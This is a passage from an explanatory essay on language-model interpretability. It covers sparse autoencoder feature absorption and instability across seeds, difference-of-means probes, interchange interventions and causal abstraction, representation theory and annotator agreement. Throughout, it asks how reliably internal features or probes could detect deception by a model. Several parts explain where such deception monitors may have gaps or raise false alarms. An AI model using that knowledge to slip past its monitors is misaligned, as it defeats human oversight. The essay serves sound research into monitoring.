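Another SAE in the same collection has a feature that fires on most tokens beginning with S but not on "short". A more specific feature, which responds to "short" and "SHORT", fires on that token instead. Chanin and colleagues call this "feature absorption".

The model still has the information that "short" begins with S. The direction of the "short" feature has a cosine of 0.12 with the direction that a probe uses to detect an initial S, about a fifth of the main S feature's cosine. But the "short" feature fires about five times as strongly as the main S feature, so it contributes a similar amount of the S direction. Switching off the "short" feature greatly weakened the model's preference for the correct first letter. When the researchers first removed the S component from the feature's direction, switching off the rest had no significant effect.

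A small calculation shows why training produces this. An SAE is trained to minimize the sum of its reconstruction error and a sparsity penalty, which in the simplest type is proportional to the sum of the feature values. Suppose the activation for an ordinary token beginning with S is s, and the activation for "short" is s + r, where r is the part specific to that word, and s and r are perpendicular vectors of length 1. Suppose also that out of 1,000 tokens, 50 begin with S, and two of those are "short".

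| | Separate features | With absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of the S feature | s | s |
| Direction of the "short" feature | r | s + r |
| Values on each of the other 48 S tokens | S = 1, short = 0 | S = 1, short = 0 |
| Values on each "short" | S = 1, short = 1 | S = 0, short = 1 |
| Reconstruction of "short" | s + r | s + r |
| Sum of feature values | 48 + 2 × 2 = 52 | 48 + 2 × 1 = 50 |

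With absorption, the SAE computes the S feature by taking the dot product of the activation with s − r. This gives 1 on an ordinary S token, but (s − r)·(s + r) = 1 − 1 = 0 on "short". Both versions reconstruct every token perfectly, so training favours the one with the lower penalty.

More generally, let p be the share of inputs with both the general and the specific property, and q the share with only the general one. If δ runs from 0 for no absorption to 1 for full absorption, the penalty is proportional to p(2 − δ) + q, so it falls as δ rises whenever p is above zero. Many SAEs keep every direction at length 1, which would increase the absorbing feature's value from 1 to √2 (about 1.41). That is still less than the total of 2 for separate features.

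Chanin and colleagues confirmed the mechanism on artificial data with four known directions. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but showed absorption when one direction (the specific one) occurred only alongside another (the general one). It still showed some absorption when the specific direction appeared without the general one 5% of the time. They also found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and found more of it in larger and sparser SAEs.

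The S feature therefore picks out "tokens that begin with S, except 'short'". That class is well defined, but it isn't a concept people have. The exception exists because the dictionary contains a separate feature for "short", not because of spelling, and another dictionary could have different exceptions. A feature for deception could have similar gaps. If the dictionary also has a feature for phishing emails, the deception feature might not activate on phishing, and its label could still score well on a random sample of text. Pooling features can repair a split, but a researcher who wanted to repair absorption this way would have to find every specific feature that activates in place of the general one.

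### Looking for basic units

Even if small dictionaries miss concepts and large ones split them, an SAE of some size might still find the model's basic units. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (none of its units can be divided further).

"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tests whether SAEs are complete by inserting features from larger SAEs into smaller ones, using SAEs with between 768 and 98,304 features trained on GPT-2 Small. If an added feature improves the reconstruction, the smaller SAE was missing some information. Features with no close counterpart in the smaller SAE tended to improve it. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest SAE, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest, including one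 for the phrase "make sure". Small dictionaries therefore leave some things out and describe others coarsely.

To test whether features are atomic, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the directions of the first. This "meta-SAE" rebuilt each of the 49,152 directions from about four of the 2,304 in its own dictionary. The direction for Albert Einstein decomposed into directions for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. They then gave GPT-4o-mini the descriptions of a feature's components and asked it to pick the feature from five options. The model was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

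The sparsity penalty used to train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) may favour compound features. Six features can represent three colours and three shapes separately, but a blue square then activates two of them. An SAE with nine features can give each combination its own, so a blue square activates only one. A larger dictionary may therefore contain more compound concepts instead of more basic ones.

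The experiment is good evidence that the directions in a large SAE are not independent units, but weaker evidence about the parts of concepts. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variation in the directions, and the description "famous German scientist" fits many people besides Einstein. The components of the "rugby" feature include references to Ireland and words starting with R, which help to locate the direction but don't belong in a definition of rugby. Leask and colleagues leave open whether canonical units exist, and advise researchers to try several dictionary sizes and choose one that suits the task.

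### Training the same SAE twice

A researcher can have reasons for choosing a dictionary size, but not for preferring one random seed to another. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compares SAEs that differ only in their seeds. Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines when it fires, and a decoder vector, which is the direction it adds to the reconstruction. Paulo and Belrose paired the features of two SAEs one to one to maximize the average cosine similarity, once using the encoder vectors and once the decoder vectors. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

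Two SAEs with 131,000 features each, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features. SAEs with about 33,000 features, trained on the much smaller Pythia-160M, shared 42%. Larger dictionaries overlapped less, and longer training increased the overlap. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in any one of them had no counterpart in the other eight.

Many of the features that failed to recur were easy to interpret. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label had a detection score of 0.865. Its partner in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of about 0.10 with it and fired on characters inside longer words. Someone with only the first SAE would have no reason to suspect that the feature depended on the seed. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up activations, but not a list of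 the features the model truly uses.

### The case for measuring consistency

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, think this conclusion is too pessimistic. They want researchers to report how consistent their features are between runs, and they propose a measure called the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient. For two dictionaries A and B with n features each, it is

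PW-MCC(A, B) = (1/n) × max Σ |cos(aᵢ, bⱼ)|

The sum is over pairs of decoder vectors, and the maximum is over all one-to-one pairings of the features. A score of 1 means that the dictionaries contain the same vectors, ignoring order, length and sign.

On Pythia-160M, TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number k of features active on each token, had a consistency score of about 0.80. They reached about 0.97 in an artificial test where the SAE had exactly as many features as the data. Consistency was also higher for the features that fired most often, with an average cosine between paired features of 0.96, compared with 0.51 for the rarest group. A language model rated how similar the labels of paired features were on a scale from 1 to 10. The average rating was 8.3 for the pairs with the highest cosines and 1.7 for those with the lowest.

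The score of 0.80 is an average, so it doesn't mean that the dictionaries share 80% of their features. If every pair had a cosine of 0.80, all the pairs would pass a cut-off of 0.7. If 60% of pairs had a cosine of 1 and the rest had 0.5, the average would still be 0.80, but only 60% would pass. Song and colleagues also used smaller dictionaries than those in the Llama experiment and chose the training settings that gave the highest consistency, so their result and the 30% figure can both be right.

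Two later studies calculated the share of features that recur across several runs. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained three SAEs on Pythia-70m at each of several sparsity levels. The table compares results for TopK SAEs.

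| Study | Model | Features in each SAE | What the figure measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | about 131,000 | share matched on both vectors in one other run | 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M | about 33,000 | share matched on both vectors in one other run | 42% |
| Song and colleagues | Pythia-160M | about 16,000 | average cosine between paired features | 0.80 |
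| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | about 16,000 | share matched in at least 95% of other runs | 52% |
| Lim and colleagues, k = 64 | Pythia-70m | about 8,000 | share matched in both other runs | 64% |
| Lim and colleagues, k = 256 | Pythia-70m | about 8,000 | share matched in both other runs | 3% |

The last two rows come from the same model and training data. Features that hardly ever fired account for part of the collapse at k = 256, but only about 16% of the other features were stable.

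Researchers also disagree about which type of SAE is most consistent. Song and colleagues found that TopK SAEs were more consistent than standard ones, which penalise the sum of the feature values. Paulo and Belrose found the opposite, as did Gerasimov and colleagues, who classed 81% of features as stable in a standard SAE and 52% in a TopK SAE of similar sparsity. However, the standard SAE reconstructed activations less accurately. Many features in Song and colleagues' standard SAEs rarely fired, which lowered those SAEs' average consistency, but nobody has shown that this explains the whole disagreement.

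Most of these figures also depend on a cosine similarity cut-off of 0.7. This allows the same drift as a chain of paraphrases, because two features could both match a third while being at right angles to each other.

Lim and colleagues offer a check that takes less compute than training several SAEs. A simple classifier used six statistics from a single run to predict which features would recur, with an AUROC of 0.87. The best single predictor was how close a feature's direction was to its ten nearest neighbours. Features in crowded regions recurred more often than isolated ones, the opposite of what the researchers had expected.

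### Similar performance from different features

Two dictionaries that perform equally well may not contain the same features. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) tested this by comparing SAEs trained on 5 million, 25 million or 50 million tokens with one trained on 500 million. Even 5 million tokens gave reconstructions nearly as good as 500 million did. Performance was also similar on a test of how well the single best feature recognises a given concept. Results on other tests varied more, but did not consistently favour more data.

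The features themselves were much less alike. For one type of SAE on Gemma 2 2B, only 2.2% of features in the 5-million-token version met Paulo and Belrose's definition of a shared feature. This rose to 16.9% at 25 million tokens and 28.9% at 50 million. Under a looser test, which required only that the encoder and decoder pairings agree on a partner, the figure was 67% even at 5 million. But features that pass this looser test can still respond to very different inputs. In one such pair, the feature from the smaller run responded to medical words, especially about cancer, while its partner responded to mathematical expressions and code.

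A dictionary can pass standard tests even if its individual features aren't reproducible. Ghosh and colleagues prove that dictionaries trained on different amounts of data will converge if, among other conditions, there is a single best dictionary and training finds it. More data can't guarantee either condition.

### Is there a right grain?

One explanation for the instability is that there is no fact about how finely a model divides its concepts, and each SAE imposes one of many possible divisions. Another is that the model has a definite set of features and SAEs recover them poorly.

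*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) considers concepts that lie along a continuous curve or surface in activation space. The first explanation would be correct for such concepts. Suppose a model represents the years of the twentieth century along a curve. One SAE might divide it at 1910, 1920 and 1930, and another at 1915, 1925 and 1935. Both would cover the whole curve, and neither set of boundaries would be wrong.

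However, SAEs can also disagree when there is a right answer. Gerasimov and colleagues created artificial data from 100 known directions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Their SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run, but features for the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Because the researchers had built those directions into the data, the disagreement could only be a failure of the method. Disagreement between runs therefore doesn't show that there is no correct level of detail for dividing concepts.

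The unstable features in GPT-2 may have a similar origin. They lay in much the same region of activation space in every run, but the SAEs divided that region differently. Removing them damaged the model's predictions much less than removing stable features, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable ones. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply, although the labels still scored well. The stability therefore seems to reflect something the model learned.

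Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, make the strongest case for a definite set of features. They assume that every activation is an exact sum of at most K directions from a fixed set, and that the directions occur in sufficiently varied combinations. They prove that, under some further geometric conditions, no other dictionary can describe all the activations exactly while using fewer directions per input. A dictionary with fewer directions in total would need at least 2K directions for some inputs. They also prove that, with suitable sparsity, small SAEs should recover the most common of these "atoms", and larger SAEs should keep these and add rarer ones.

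They tested this on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the features in SAEs with roughly 4,000 features had a match in every larger SAE they trained, up to 131,000 features. In some cases a broad feature disappeared in a larger SAE and then returned in a still larger one, alongside its narrower versions. The theory predicts this pattern, which would be hard to explain if larger SAEs only divided concepts more finely.

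The proof rules out the dictionary of compound features, such as "blue square" and "red circle", only because it assumes that the strengths of the colour and the shape can vary independently. If both always appear at full strength, nine compound features can describe every coloured shape with one feature active at a time. The experiments also used embedding models, so the activations inside a chatbot may not have the same structure.

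The divisions are unlikely to be entirely arbitrary, since many features recur across seeds and some recur across a thirtyfold change in dictionary size. Either a poor tool or a continuous concept could explain why the other features don't recur. But recurrence doesn't prove that a feature divides concepts at the right level of detail. Every run is trained to reduce the same sparsity penalty, so a hundred SAEs could all have a "starts with S" feature that doesn't fire on "short".

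Even a complete list of the model's atoms wouldn't determine how broad the concept of deception should be. The model might have separate atoms for lying, bluffing and leaving out an important fact, and people disagree about whether all three count as deception. Someone who wants to detect deception has to decide which cases count before looking for a feature, or a group of features, that covers them all, including those for which the dictionary has a more specific feature.

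## Sorting inputs by their effect on the model

A researcher can compare inputs by what the model does with them rather than by what they mean. On this view, two inputs express the same concept for a model if they have the same effect on its later computation. Quine's stimulus meaning applied a similar test to people, but the linguist in his thought experiment could only observe whether they assented or dissented. With a model, a researcher can also change the internal state in the middle of a run and measure the effect.

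Two different texts almost never have exactly the same effect on a model, because the probabilities it gives for the next word will differ at least slightly. After a lie about the test results, for example, a model will probably continue in the language of the lie, whether English or Serbian, even if it withholds the test log in both cases. The researcher therefore has to specify what the inputs must have the same effect on.

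### Contrast pairs

Pairs of examples that differ in only one respect can specify a concept. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) defines a concept as any factor that one can vary on its own. For example, replacing "king" with "queen" changes only the monarch's sex, while replacing it with the French "roi" changes only the language. Each concept therefore has its own set of contrast pairs.

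A language model stores a vector γ(y) for each word y that it can produce. According to Park and colleagues' version of the linear representation hypothesis, the difference between the two vectors points the same way for every contrast pair of a given concept. The difference γ(queen) − γ(king) may be longer or shorter than γ(woman) − γ(man), but the two should be parallel. With n pairs, the average difference gives an estimate of the shared direction:

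v = (1/n) × Σ (γ(yᵢ⁺) − γ(yᵢ⁻))

Here yᵢ⁺ and yᵢ⁻ are the two words in pair i, such as a female word and its male counterpart. The result is the mean of the female vectors minus the mean of the male vectors, so researchers call it a difference of means.

This direction affects which words the model produces. The model turns the text so far into a vector λ, and the probability of each next word y is proportional to exp(λ · γ(y)). It follows that

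ln [P(queen) / P(king)] = λ · (γ(queen) − γ(king))

If the difference is parallel to v, the right-hand side is a positive multiple of λ · v. The same is true for "woman" and "man". Any change to the text that raises λ · v therefore favours the female word in every pair.

Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts on Llama 2, including verb tenses, plurals and translations between languages. For 26 of them, the differences lined up with the average direction much better than the differences between random words did. The exception was the relation between a thing and one of its parts. They also used the directions to change the model's predictions. After "Long live the", the most likely next word was "king". Adding enough of the female direction to λ made "queen" the most likely word and moved "king" out of the top five. In a similar test, the same direction didn't change the odds of "King" against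 "king", as expected if sex and capitalisation are separate concepts.

These experiments covered only the vectors at the model's final step, while most monitors read earlier layers. The definition also requires a concept to have a natural contrast. Park, Choe and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, point out that many concepts, such as whether a text is about an animal, lack one, and they extend the theory to cover them. Deception has too many contrasts, since a lie differs from a true answer, an honest mistake and a refusal to answer, and each contrast could give a different direction.

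### Pairs that differ in two respects

Researchers also apply the difference of means to activations inside a model, using pairs of texts instead of pairs of output words. The method works only if the pairs differ in nothing but the concept. Suppose a layer's activations have two numbers, the first higher for French words and the second higher for female ones. One researcher looks for a "female" direction using the pairs king/queen and uncle/aunt. The differences are (1, 4) and (−1, 4), so v = (0, 4). Another researcher uses king/reine and uncle/tante, which also differ in language. Both differences are (6, 4), so v = (6, 4).

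Each researcher scores a word by taking the dot product of its activation with v. The cut-off is halfway between the average scores of the male words and the female words in the researcher's own pairs.

| Word | Activation | Score with v = (0, 4), cut-off 10 | Score with v = (6, 4), cut-off 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| king | (0, 1) | 4, male | 4, male |
| uncle | (1, 0) | 0, male | 6, male |
| queen | (1, 5) | 20, female | 26, male |
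| aunt | (0, 4) | 16, female | 16, male |
| roi (king) | (6, 1) | 4, male | 40, female |
| oncle (uncle) | (7, 0) | 0, male | 42, female |
| reine (queen) | (6, 5) | 20, female | 56, female |
| tante (aunt) | (7, 4) | 16, female | 58, female |

The careless researcher's detector correctly classifies all four words used to build it but misclassifies the other four, because it detects French. Adding more pairs of the same kind wouldn't help because they would give roughly the same average. Joshi and colleagues make this point about a method that learns concepts from paired texts. If sentiment and topic always change together in the pairs, the method can't identify either one separately. The instruction pairs used to train deception probes carry the same risk.

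The numbers also depend on the units. Suppose we divide the first number of every activation by six and adjust the rest of the model so that every output stays the same. The careless pairs now give v = (1, 4), with a cut-off of about 10.6. "Queen" scores about 20 and "roi" scores 5, and the faulty detector now sorts all eight words correctly. The model treats the words as before, so neither the old sorting nor the new one can simply reflect how the model treats them.

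Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, explain the error. The researchers in the example took a difference of means, which is a displacement from one activation to another, and used it as if it were a probe, which is a rule for reading a number off an activation. When the units change, displacements and probes have to change in opposite ways. Dividing a coordinate by six divides that part of a displacement by six but multiplies that part of a probe by six. Yao and colleagues want researchers to specify, for every claim about a representation, which changes in the model's coordinates leave the representation the same. They are asking for an equivalence criterion for representations instead of inputs.

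### Swapping internal states

A direction that sorts inputs correctly may still have no effect on what the model does. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, discuss Othello-GPT, a small language model that researchers trained on lists of Othello moves without ever showing it a board. A probe could identify from the model's activations whether each square was black, white or blank, with an error rate of 1.7%. However, the activations might have recorded only the moves, and the probe might have learned to work out the board from them. To check, the researchers edited the activations so that the probe's output would be a different board, and the model's choice of moves changed.

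An interchange intervention does this more carefully, by replacing part of the model's state with the state from another real input. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, illustrate the theory behind it with a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The subject sees two pairs of objects and has to say whether the pairs match, in the sense that both contain identical objects or both contain different ones. A natural hypothesis is that a network trained on this task first works out whether the first pair is the same, then does so for the second pair, and finally compares the two results. To test whether a particular part of the network stores the result for the first pair, a researcher takes these steps:

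1. Run the network on one input, the base, and note its answer.
2. Run it on another input, the source, and save the state of the part in question.
3. Run the base again, but replace that part's state with the saved one.
4. Work out what the hypothesis predicts, by putting the source's result for the first pair into the base calculation.
5. Compare the network's answer with the prediction, and repeat for many pairs of inputs.

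The share of correct predictions is the interchange intervention accuracy. The table gives a base and two possible sources.

| Input | First pair | Second pair | Normal answer | Predicted answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | circle, circle | star, star | match | |
| Source A | circle, square | moon, star | match | no match |
| Source B | square, square | moon, star | no match | match |

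With source A, both inputs normally give "match", but the swap should produce "no match", because the network then compares a pair of different items with a pair of identical items. With source B, the swap should have no effect. If the part stored the final answer, the swap would have no effect with source A and would change the output with source B.

The swap with source B tests invariance, whereas the one with source A tests discrimination. If swapping the states for two circles and two squares never changes the answer, the method groups them together because the network treats them as the same for this purpose, however different their activations are.

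The general condition comes from a theory called causal abstraction. Let L be the network and H the simpler algorithm that is supposed to describe it. For every intervention i in a chosen set,

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

Lᵢ is the network after the intervention, and ω(i) is the corresponding intervention on the algorithm. Run gives the values of all the variables, and τ translates the network's values into the algorithm's. The equation requires that changing the network and then translating the result gives the same values as making the matching change in the algorithm.

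Geiger and colleagues write out a small network that satisfies it. For objects coded as numbers x₁ and x₂, two of its units compute max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁). Both units output zero if the objects are the same. The inputs 5 and 2 give (3, 0), and the inputs 2 and 9 give (0, 7). The translation τ maps both results to "different". In a network trained on the task, researchers could not find any set of individual units that worked this way, but they found the expected structure after rotating the activations.

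### Information, use and error

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, draws on the philosophy of cognitive science to say when part of a model represents a property of its input. Geiger and colleagues summarise her three conditions:

- **Information:** the state carries information about the property.
- **Use:** the model uses that information to perform the task.
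- **Misrepresentation:** the state can be wrong about the property.

Most of the evidence for feature labels concerns only the first condition. A high detection score or an accurate probe shows that a state carries information, and an interchange intervention can show that the model uses it. Even then, the conclusion is limited to what the researcher tested. Joshi and colleagues give the example of making a model refuse a request by changing its activations. Success would show that the change affects refusal under the tested conditions, but not that the researcher has found the only mechanism behind refusals or that the change would stop a new kind of jailbreak (a prompt meant to get around the model's safety training).

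The third condition is harder to satisfy than it sounds. Suppose both faces in a pair are smiling, but an intervention puts the network into its "different" state, and the network gives the wrong answer. We can call the state wrong only if we already know that it is supposed to track sameness.

Geiger and colleagues show why this matters when the mistake arises naturally. Suppose a network handles every pair of faces correctly, except that it treats one pair of different faces as the same. One can describe it in the obvious way, as checking for sameness and making one mistake, or as checking whether the faces are either the same or that particular pair. The second description fits the network perfectly and leaves no mistake to explain. If the most accurate description is always the best, a network can never misrepresent anything. To say that it made a mistake, one has to prefer the less accurate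 description for some other reason, such as its simplicity.

### Dogs, and horses in fog

The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, explain it with a mental state that occurs when somebody sees a dog. In poor light, a horse can cause the same state. We would like to say the person has mistaken a horse for a dog. But if a state represents whatever causes it, this one represents "dog or horse in poor light", and the person has made no mistake.

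Sorting inputs by their effects shows which inputs a model treats alike, but it doesn't by itself show whether the model is wrong to do so. A person who mistakes a horse in fog for a dog will call it a dog and perhaps look around for its owner, just as they would with a real dog. By the criterion of same effect, the dog and the horse in fog express the same concept. Likewise, a model that mistakes a sarcastic remark for a lie may process it exactly as it processes lies, and the criterion would then count both as expressing the same concept.

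A state could also represent any of several things, even when nothing has gone wrong. *Use and usability* gives the example of a cell in the visual system that responds to a bright patch next to a dark one. The cell could represent an edge in the image, the boundary between two objects or a bit of texture, and it carries information about all three.

One influential answer, teleosemantics, holds that a state represents what it has the function of indicating, and that it has this function because responding to that thing helped the system, or its ancestors, succeed. A state that responds to dogs might have persisted because it helped people deal with dogs. Its response to horses in fog is a malfunction because it didn't help anyone. Landau and Keren add that function also depends on the later processes that use the state. If those processes prepare the person for something that barks, they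 suit dogs and not horses in fog, which is a reason to exclude the horses from what the state represents.

The usual objection is a thought experiment by Donald Davidson, in which lightning strikes a swamp and creates an exact copy of a person. The copy, Swampman, has no evolutionary history, so on the classical theory his states have no functions and represent nothing, although he behaves just like the original. The philosopher Nicholas Shea replies that learning can also create functions, so Swampman's states would represent nothing at first but could come to represent things as he learned from success and failure. Language models didn't evolve either, but Goldstein and Levinstein argue that their training is a selective process of the right kind.

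It seems reasonable to count training as selection, but it is less clear what training selects for. Models initially learn to predict text. If responding to lies and responding to situations in which people usually lie would have improved predictions equally on the training data, the training history gives no reason to describe a state as doing one rather than the other. Training may also set the wrong standard of error for a monitor. A state that becomes active when a con man speaks in a novel may help the model predict what he says next. The state is then doing what training selected it to do, but a monitor that uses it to detect deception by the model would raise a false alarm.

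The "starts with S" SAE feature doesn't fire on the word "short" because of how the SAE was trained, not how the model was trained, so the feature's function in the model doesn't explain this gap.

### Matching any algorithm to any network

In the trained network, the expected structure appeared only after a rotation. The general condition also allows more complicated translations, which make the test easier to pass. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if any reversible translation is allowed, every algorithm for a task matches every network that solves the task. Its main further assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations at each layer, and that at each layer some activation leads to each possible output. Roughly, a complicated enough translation can recover the input from the activation, run the algorithm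 itself, and then choose an activation that makes the network give the required answer.

They also showed that such translations can be learned in practice. Their main test with language models used sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". The proposed algorithm first checks the order of the names and then picks the right one. They trained translations between this algorithm and Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. With a flexible translation, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100% even for models with random weights, which had learned nothing.

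This is a serious problem for the criterion. If a network with random weights passes the test for an algorithm it can't carry out, passing doesn't show that the network groups inputs the way the algorithm does.

The simplest reply is to allow only linear translations, such as rotations. The results give this some support. In the 410-million-parameter model, the linear translation's accuracy followed the model's own performance fairly closely during training and came close to perfect only at the end. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but say they can't formally justify the intuition. Linear translations also sometimes scored higher than the model itself on the task, so they too may have learned part of the task.

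*Parasite Features* (2026) shows that even rotations can mislead. It considers a model with an extra neuron that affects nothing later in the model. Suppose this neuron registers the gender of a sentence's subject, with 0 for "he" and 4 for "she", and another direction controls the verb, with −1 for singular and +1 for plural. The states for "he" and "she" are then (0, −1) and (4, −1). A researcher tests the diagonal direction halfway between the two axes. The states differ by (4, 0), which has a component of (2, 2) along the diagonal. Swapping the "she" value along the diagonal into the "he" run adds this component to the "he" state, giving (2, 1), so the verb becomes plural. Gender therefore appears to control whether the verb is plural, although both subjects are singular and the model never uses the gender neuron.

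Geiger and colleagues accept Sutter and colleagues' theorem and are willing to say that the network implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, since the translation gives precise control over the network's behaviour. But they deny that every such description is an explanation. A good explanation should predict what the network will do with new inputs. If a child succeeds with shapes and faces by comparing two judgements of sameness, the child should also succeed when arrows replace the faces. A translation built to fit one set of inputs gives no reason to expect similar success on new ones.

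This reply fits one of Sutter and colleagues' own findings. A translation they tested had low accuracy on sentences with names absent from its training data. Ordinary held-out data had not revealed the problem because its sentences used familiar names. So a convincing interchange test needs inputs that differ in kind from those used to find the translation. Repeating the procedure on a copy of the network with random weights also helps, since a similar score would mean that the original result is not evidence about what the network learned. Teleosemantics also implies that the random networks represent nothing, because they have no training history to give their states a function.

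### Readable features and useful features

Two studies from 2026 suggest that sameness of activation and sameness of effect are different criteria in practice, so researchers can't use whichever is easier to measure.

*Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* compares the criteria across languages. The study gave five models the same mathematics problems in English, German, French, Spanish, Russian and Chinese. It trained one type of SAE normally and another with an extra reward for representing the same problem with similar features in different languages. The extra reward increased feature overlap at nearly every layer. The researchers then swapped the values of shared features between languages during a run and measured how much the output changed. Greater overlap didn't consistently make the features more interchangeable. In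 Google's Gemma, for example, the extra reward brought no functional benefit.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, asked whether SAEs with more accurate feature labels are also better for steering, which means changing a model's output by increasing a feature. They trained 90 SAEs, using five designs and six levels of sparsity on each of three models. For interpretability, they used detection scores for the features' labels. For steering, they added a multiple of the feature's direction to the model's activations while it answered ordinary instructions. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it expressed the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

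score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

An answer with ratings of 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5. A rating of 0 on any of them makes the whole score 0.

Kendall's tau between the two rankings was 0.298, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.159 to 0.419. Tau is 1 if the rankings agree on every pair of SAEs, 0 if they agree as often as they disagree, and −1 if they always disagree. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.298 means that the SAE with the better labels was also better for steering in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. Tau was highest, at 0.54, among the sparsest SAEs and slightly negative in the two least sparse groups. Each group had only 15 SAEs, so the negative values could easily be due to chance.

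Features with little effect on the output don't explain why interpretability correlates only weakly with steering scores. Wang and colleagues tested whether such features were hiding a stronger correlation among the rest by selecting the features that changed the model's next-word probabilities the most. Steering scores improved by an average of 52.5% over the best earlier selection method, but their correlation with interpretability fell to about zero.

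Someone who wants to detect a concept can object that steering is the wrong test, because a feature can track a concept without affecting the output, just as a thermometer can measure a room's temperature without being able to change it. Steering also pushes a feature to values it might never reach in ordinary use, and the score falls if this damages the grammar, even when the output clearly expresses the concept. These are fair reasons to use a feature as a detector, but they don't show that the model uses the feature. A researcher would have to test that at ordinary values, for instance with an interchange intervention.

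The study also compares averages for whole SAEs, each based on a sample of features. We can't tell from these averages whether a particular SAE contains a feature for deception that has an accurate label and a strong effect on the output.

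## Sorting inputs by human judgement

Sorting by human judgement counts two inputs as expressing the same concept if judges give them the same verdict. The other ways of sorting inputs also depend on verdicts, but less directly. A person or a model writes the label for a feature, native speakers decide whether a paraphrase keeps the meaning of a sentence, and whoever builds a set of contrast pairs decides which input in each pair expresses the concept. When Wang and colleagues scored SAEs for steering, a language model rated whether each answer expressed the concept.

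With several judges, a researcher also needs a rule for combining their judgements. A majority vote on whether each pair of texts belongs in the same class can fail to sort the texts into classes, because the results may not be transitive. Suppose Ann thinks texts 1, 2 and 3 are all deceptive, Ben thinks only 1 and 2 are, and Cara thinks only 2 and 3 are. Two of the three judges put texts 1 and 2 in the same class, and two put 2 and 3 in the same class, but only Ann puts 1 and 3 together. A majority vote on each text avoids this problem, and here it classifies all three as deceptive. That result doesn't show that Ben and Cara disagreed about texts 1 and 3, so researchers usually report agreement separately.

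### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure is the percentage of items on which two judges agree. But judges who ignored the items and labelled at random would also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance if each judge used each label as often as they actually did but ignored the items. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance agreement and negative for agreement below chance. The table gives invented results for two judges and two batches of 100 answers.

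| | Balanced batch | Batch with little deception |
|---|---|---|
| Both judges say "deceptive" | 40 | 5 |
| Only judge A says "deceptive" | 10 | 10 |
| Only judge B says "deceptive" | 10 | 10 |
| Neither says "deceptive" | 40 | 75 |
| Observed agreement | 80% | 80% |
| Expected agreement | 0.5² + 0.5² = 50% | 0.15² + 0.85² = 74.5% |
| Kappa | 0.60 | 0.22 |

The judges agreed on 80 answers in each batch. In the second batch, though, most of those were answers that neither judge called deceptive. At least one judge called 25 answers deceptive, and they agreed on only five of those.

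Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the share of verdict pairs on the same item in which the two verdicts differ. Dₑ is the share that would differ if one paired verdicts at random from the whole collection. The balanced batch has 200 verdicts, 100 of each kind, so two verdicts drawn at random differ with probability 100/199, or about 0.503. Alpha is then 1 − 0.20/0.503 ≈ 0.60, the same as kappa to two decimal places. For the second batch, alpha is 0.22, again the same as kappa.

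Alpha has the advantage of working with any number of judges, even when some verdicts are missing, and it can give less weight to smaller disagreements. Three annotators labelled conversations for *PerSo* (2026), a benchmark about persuasion, and alpha was within 0.003 of a multi-judge version of kappa. Alpha was 0.91 for labels about belief, 0.71 for intent and 0.62 for emotion, so the same people can agree well about one mental state and much less about another.

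### When 76% is worse than 68%

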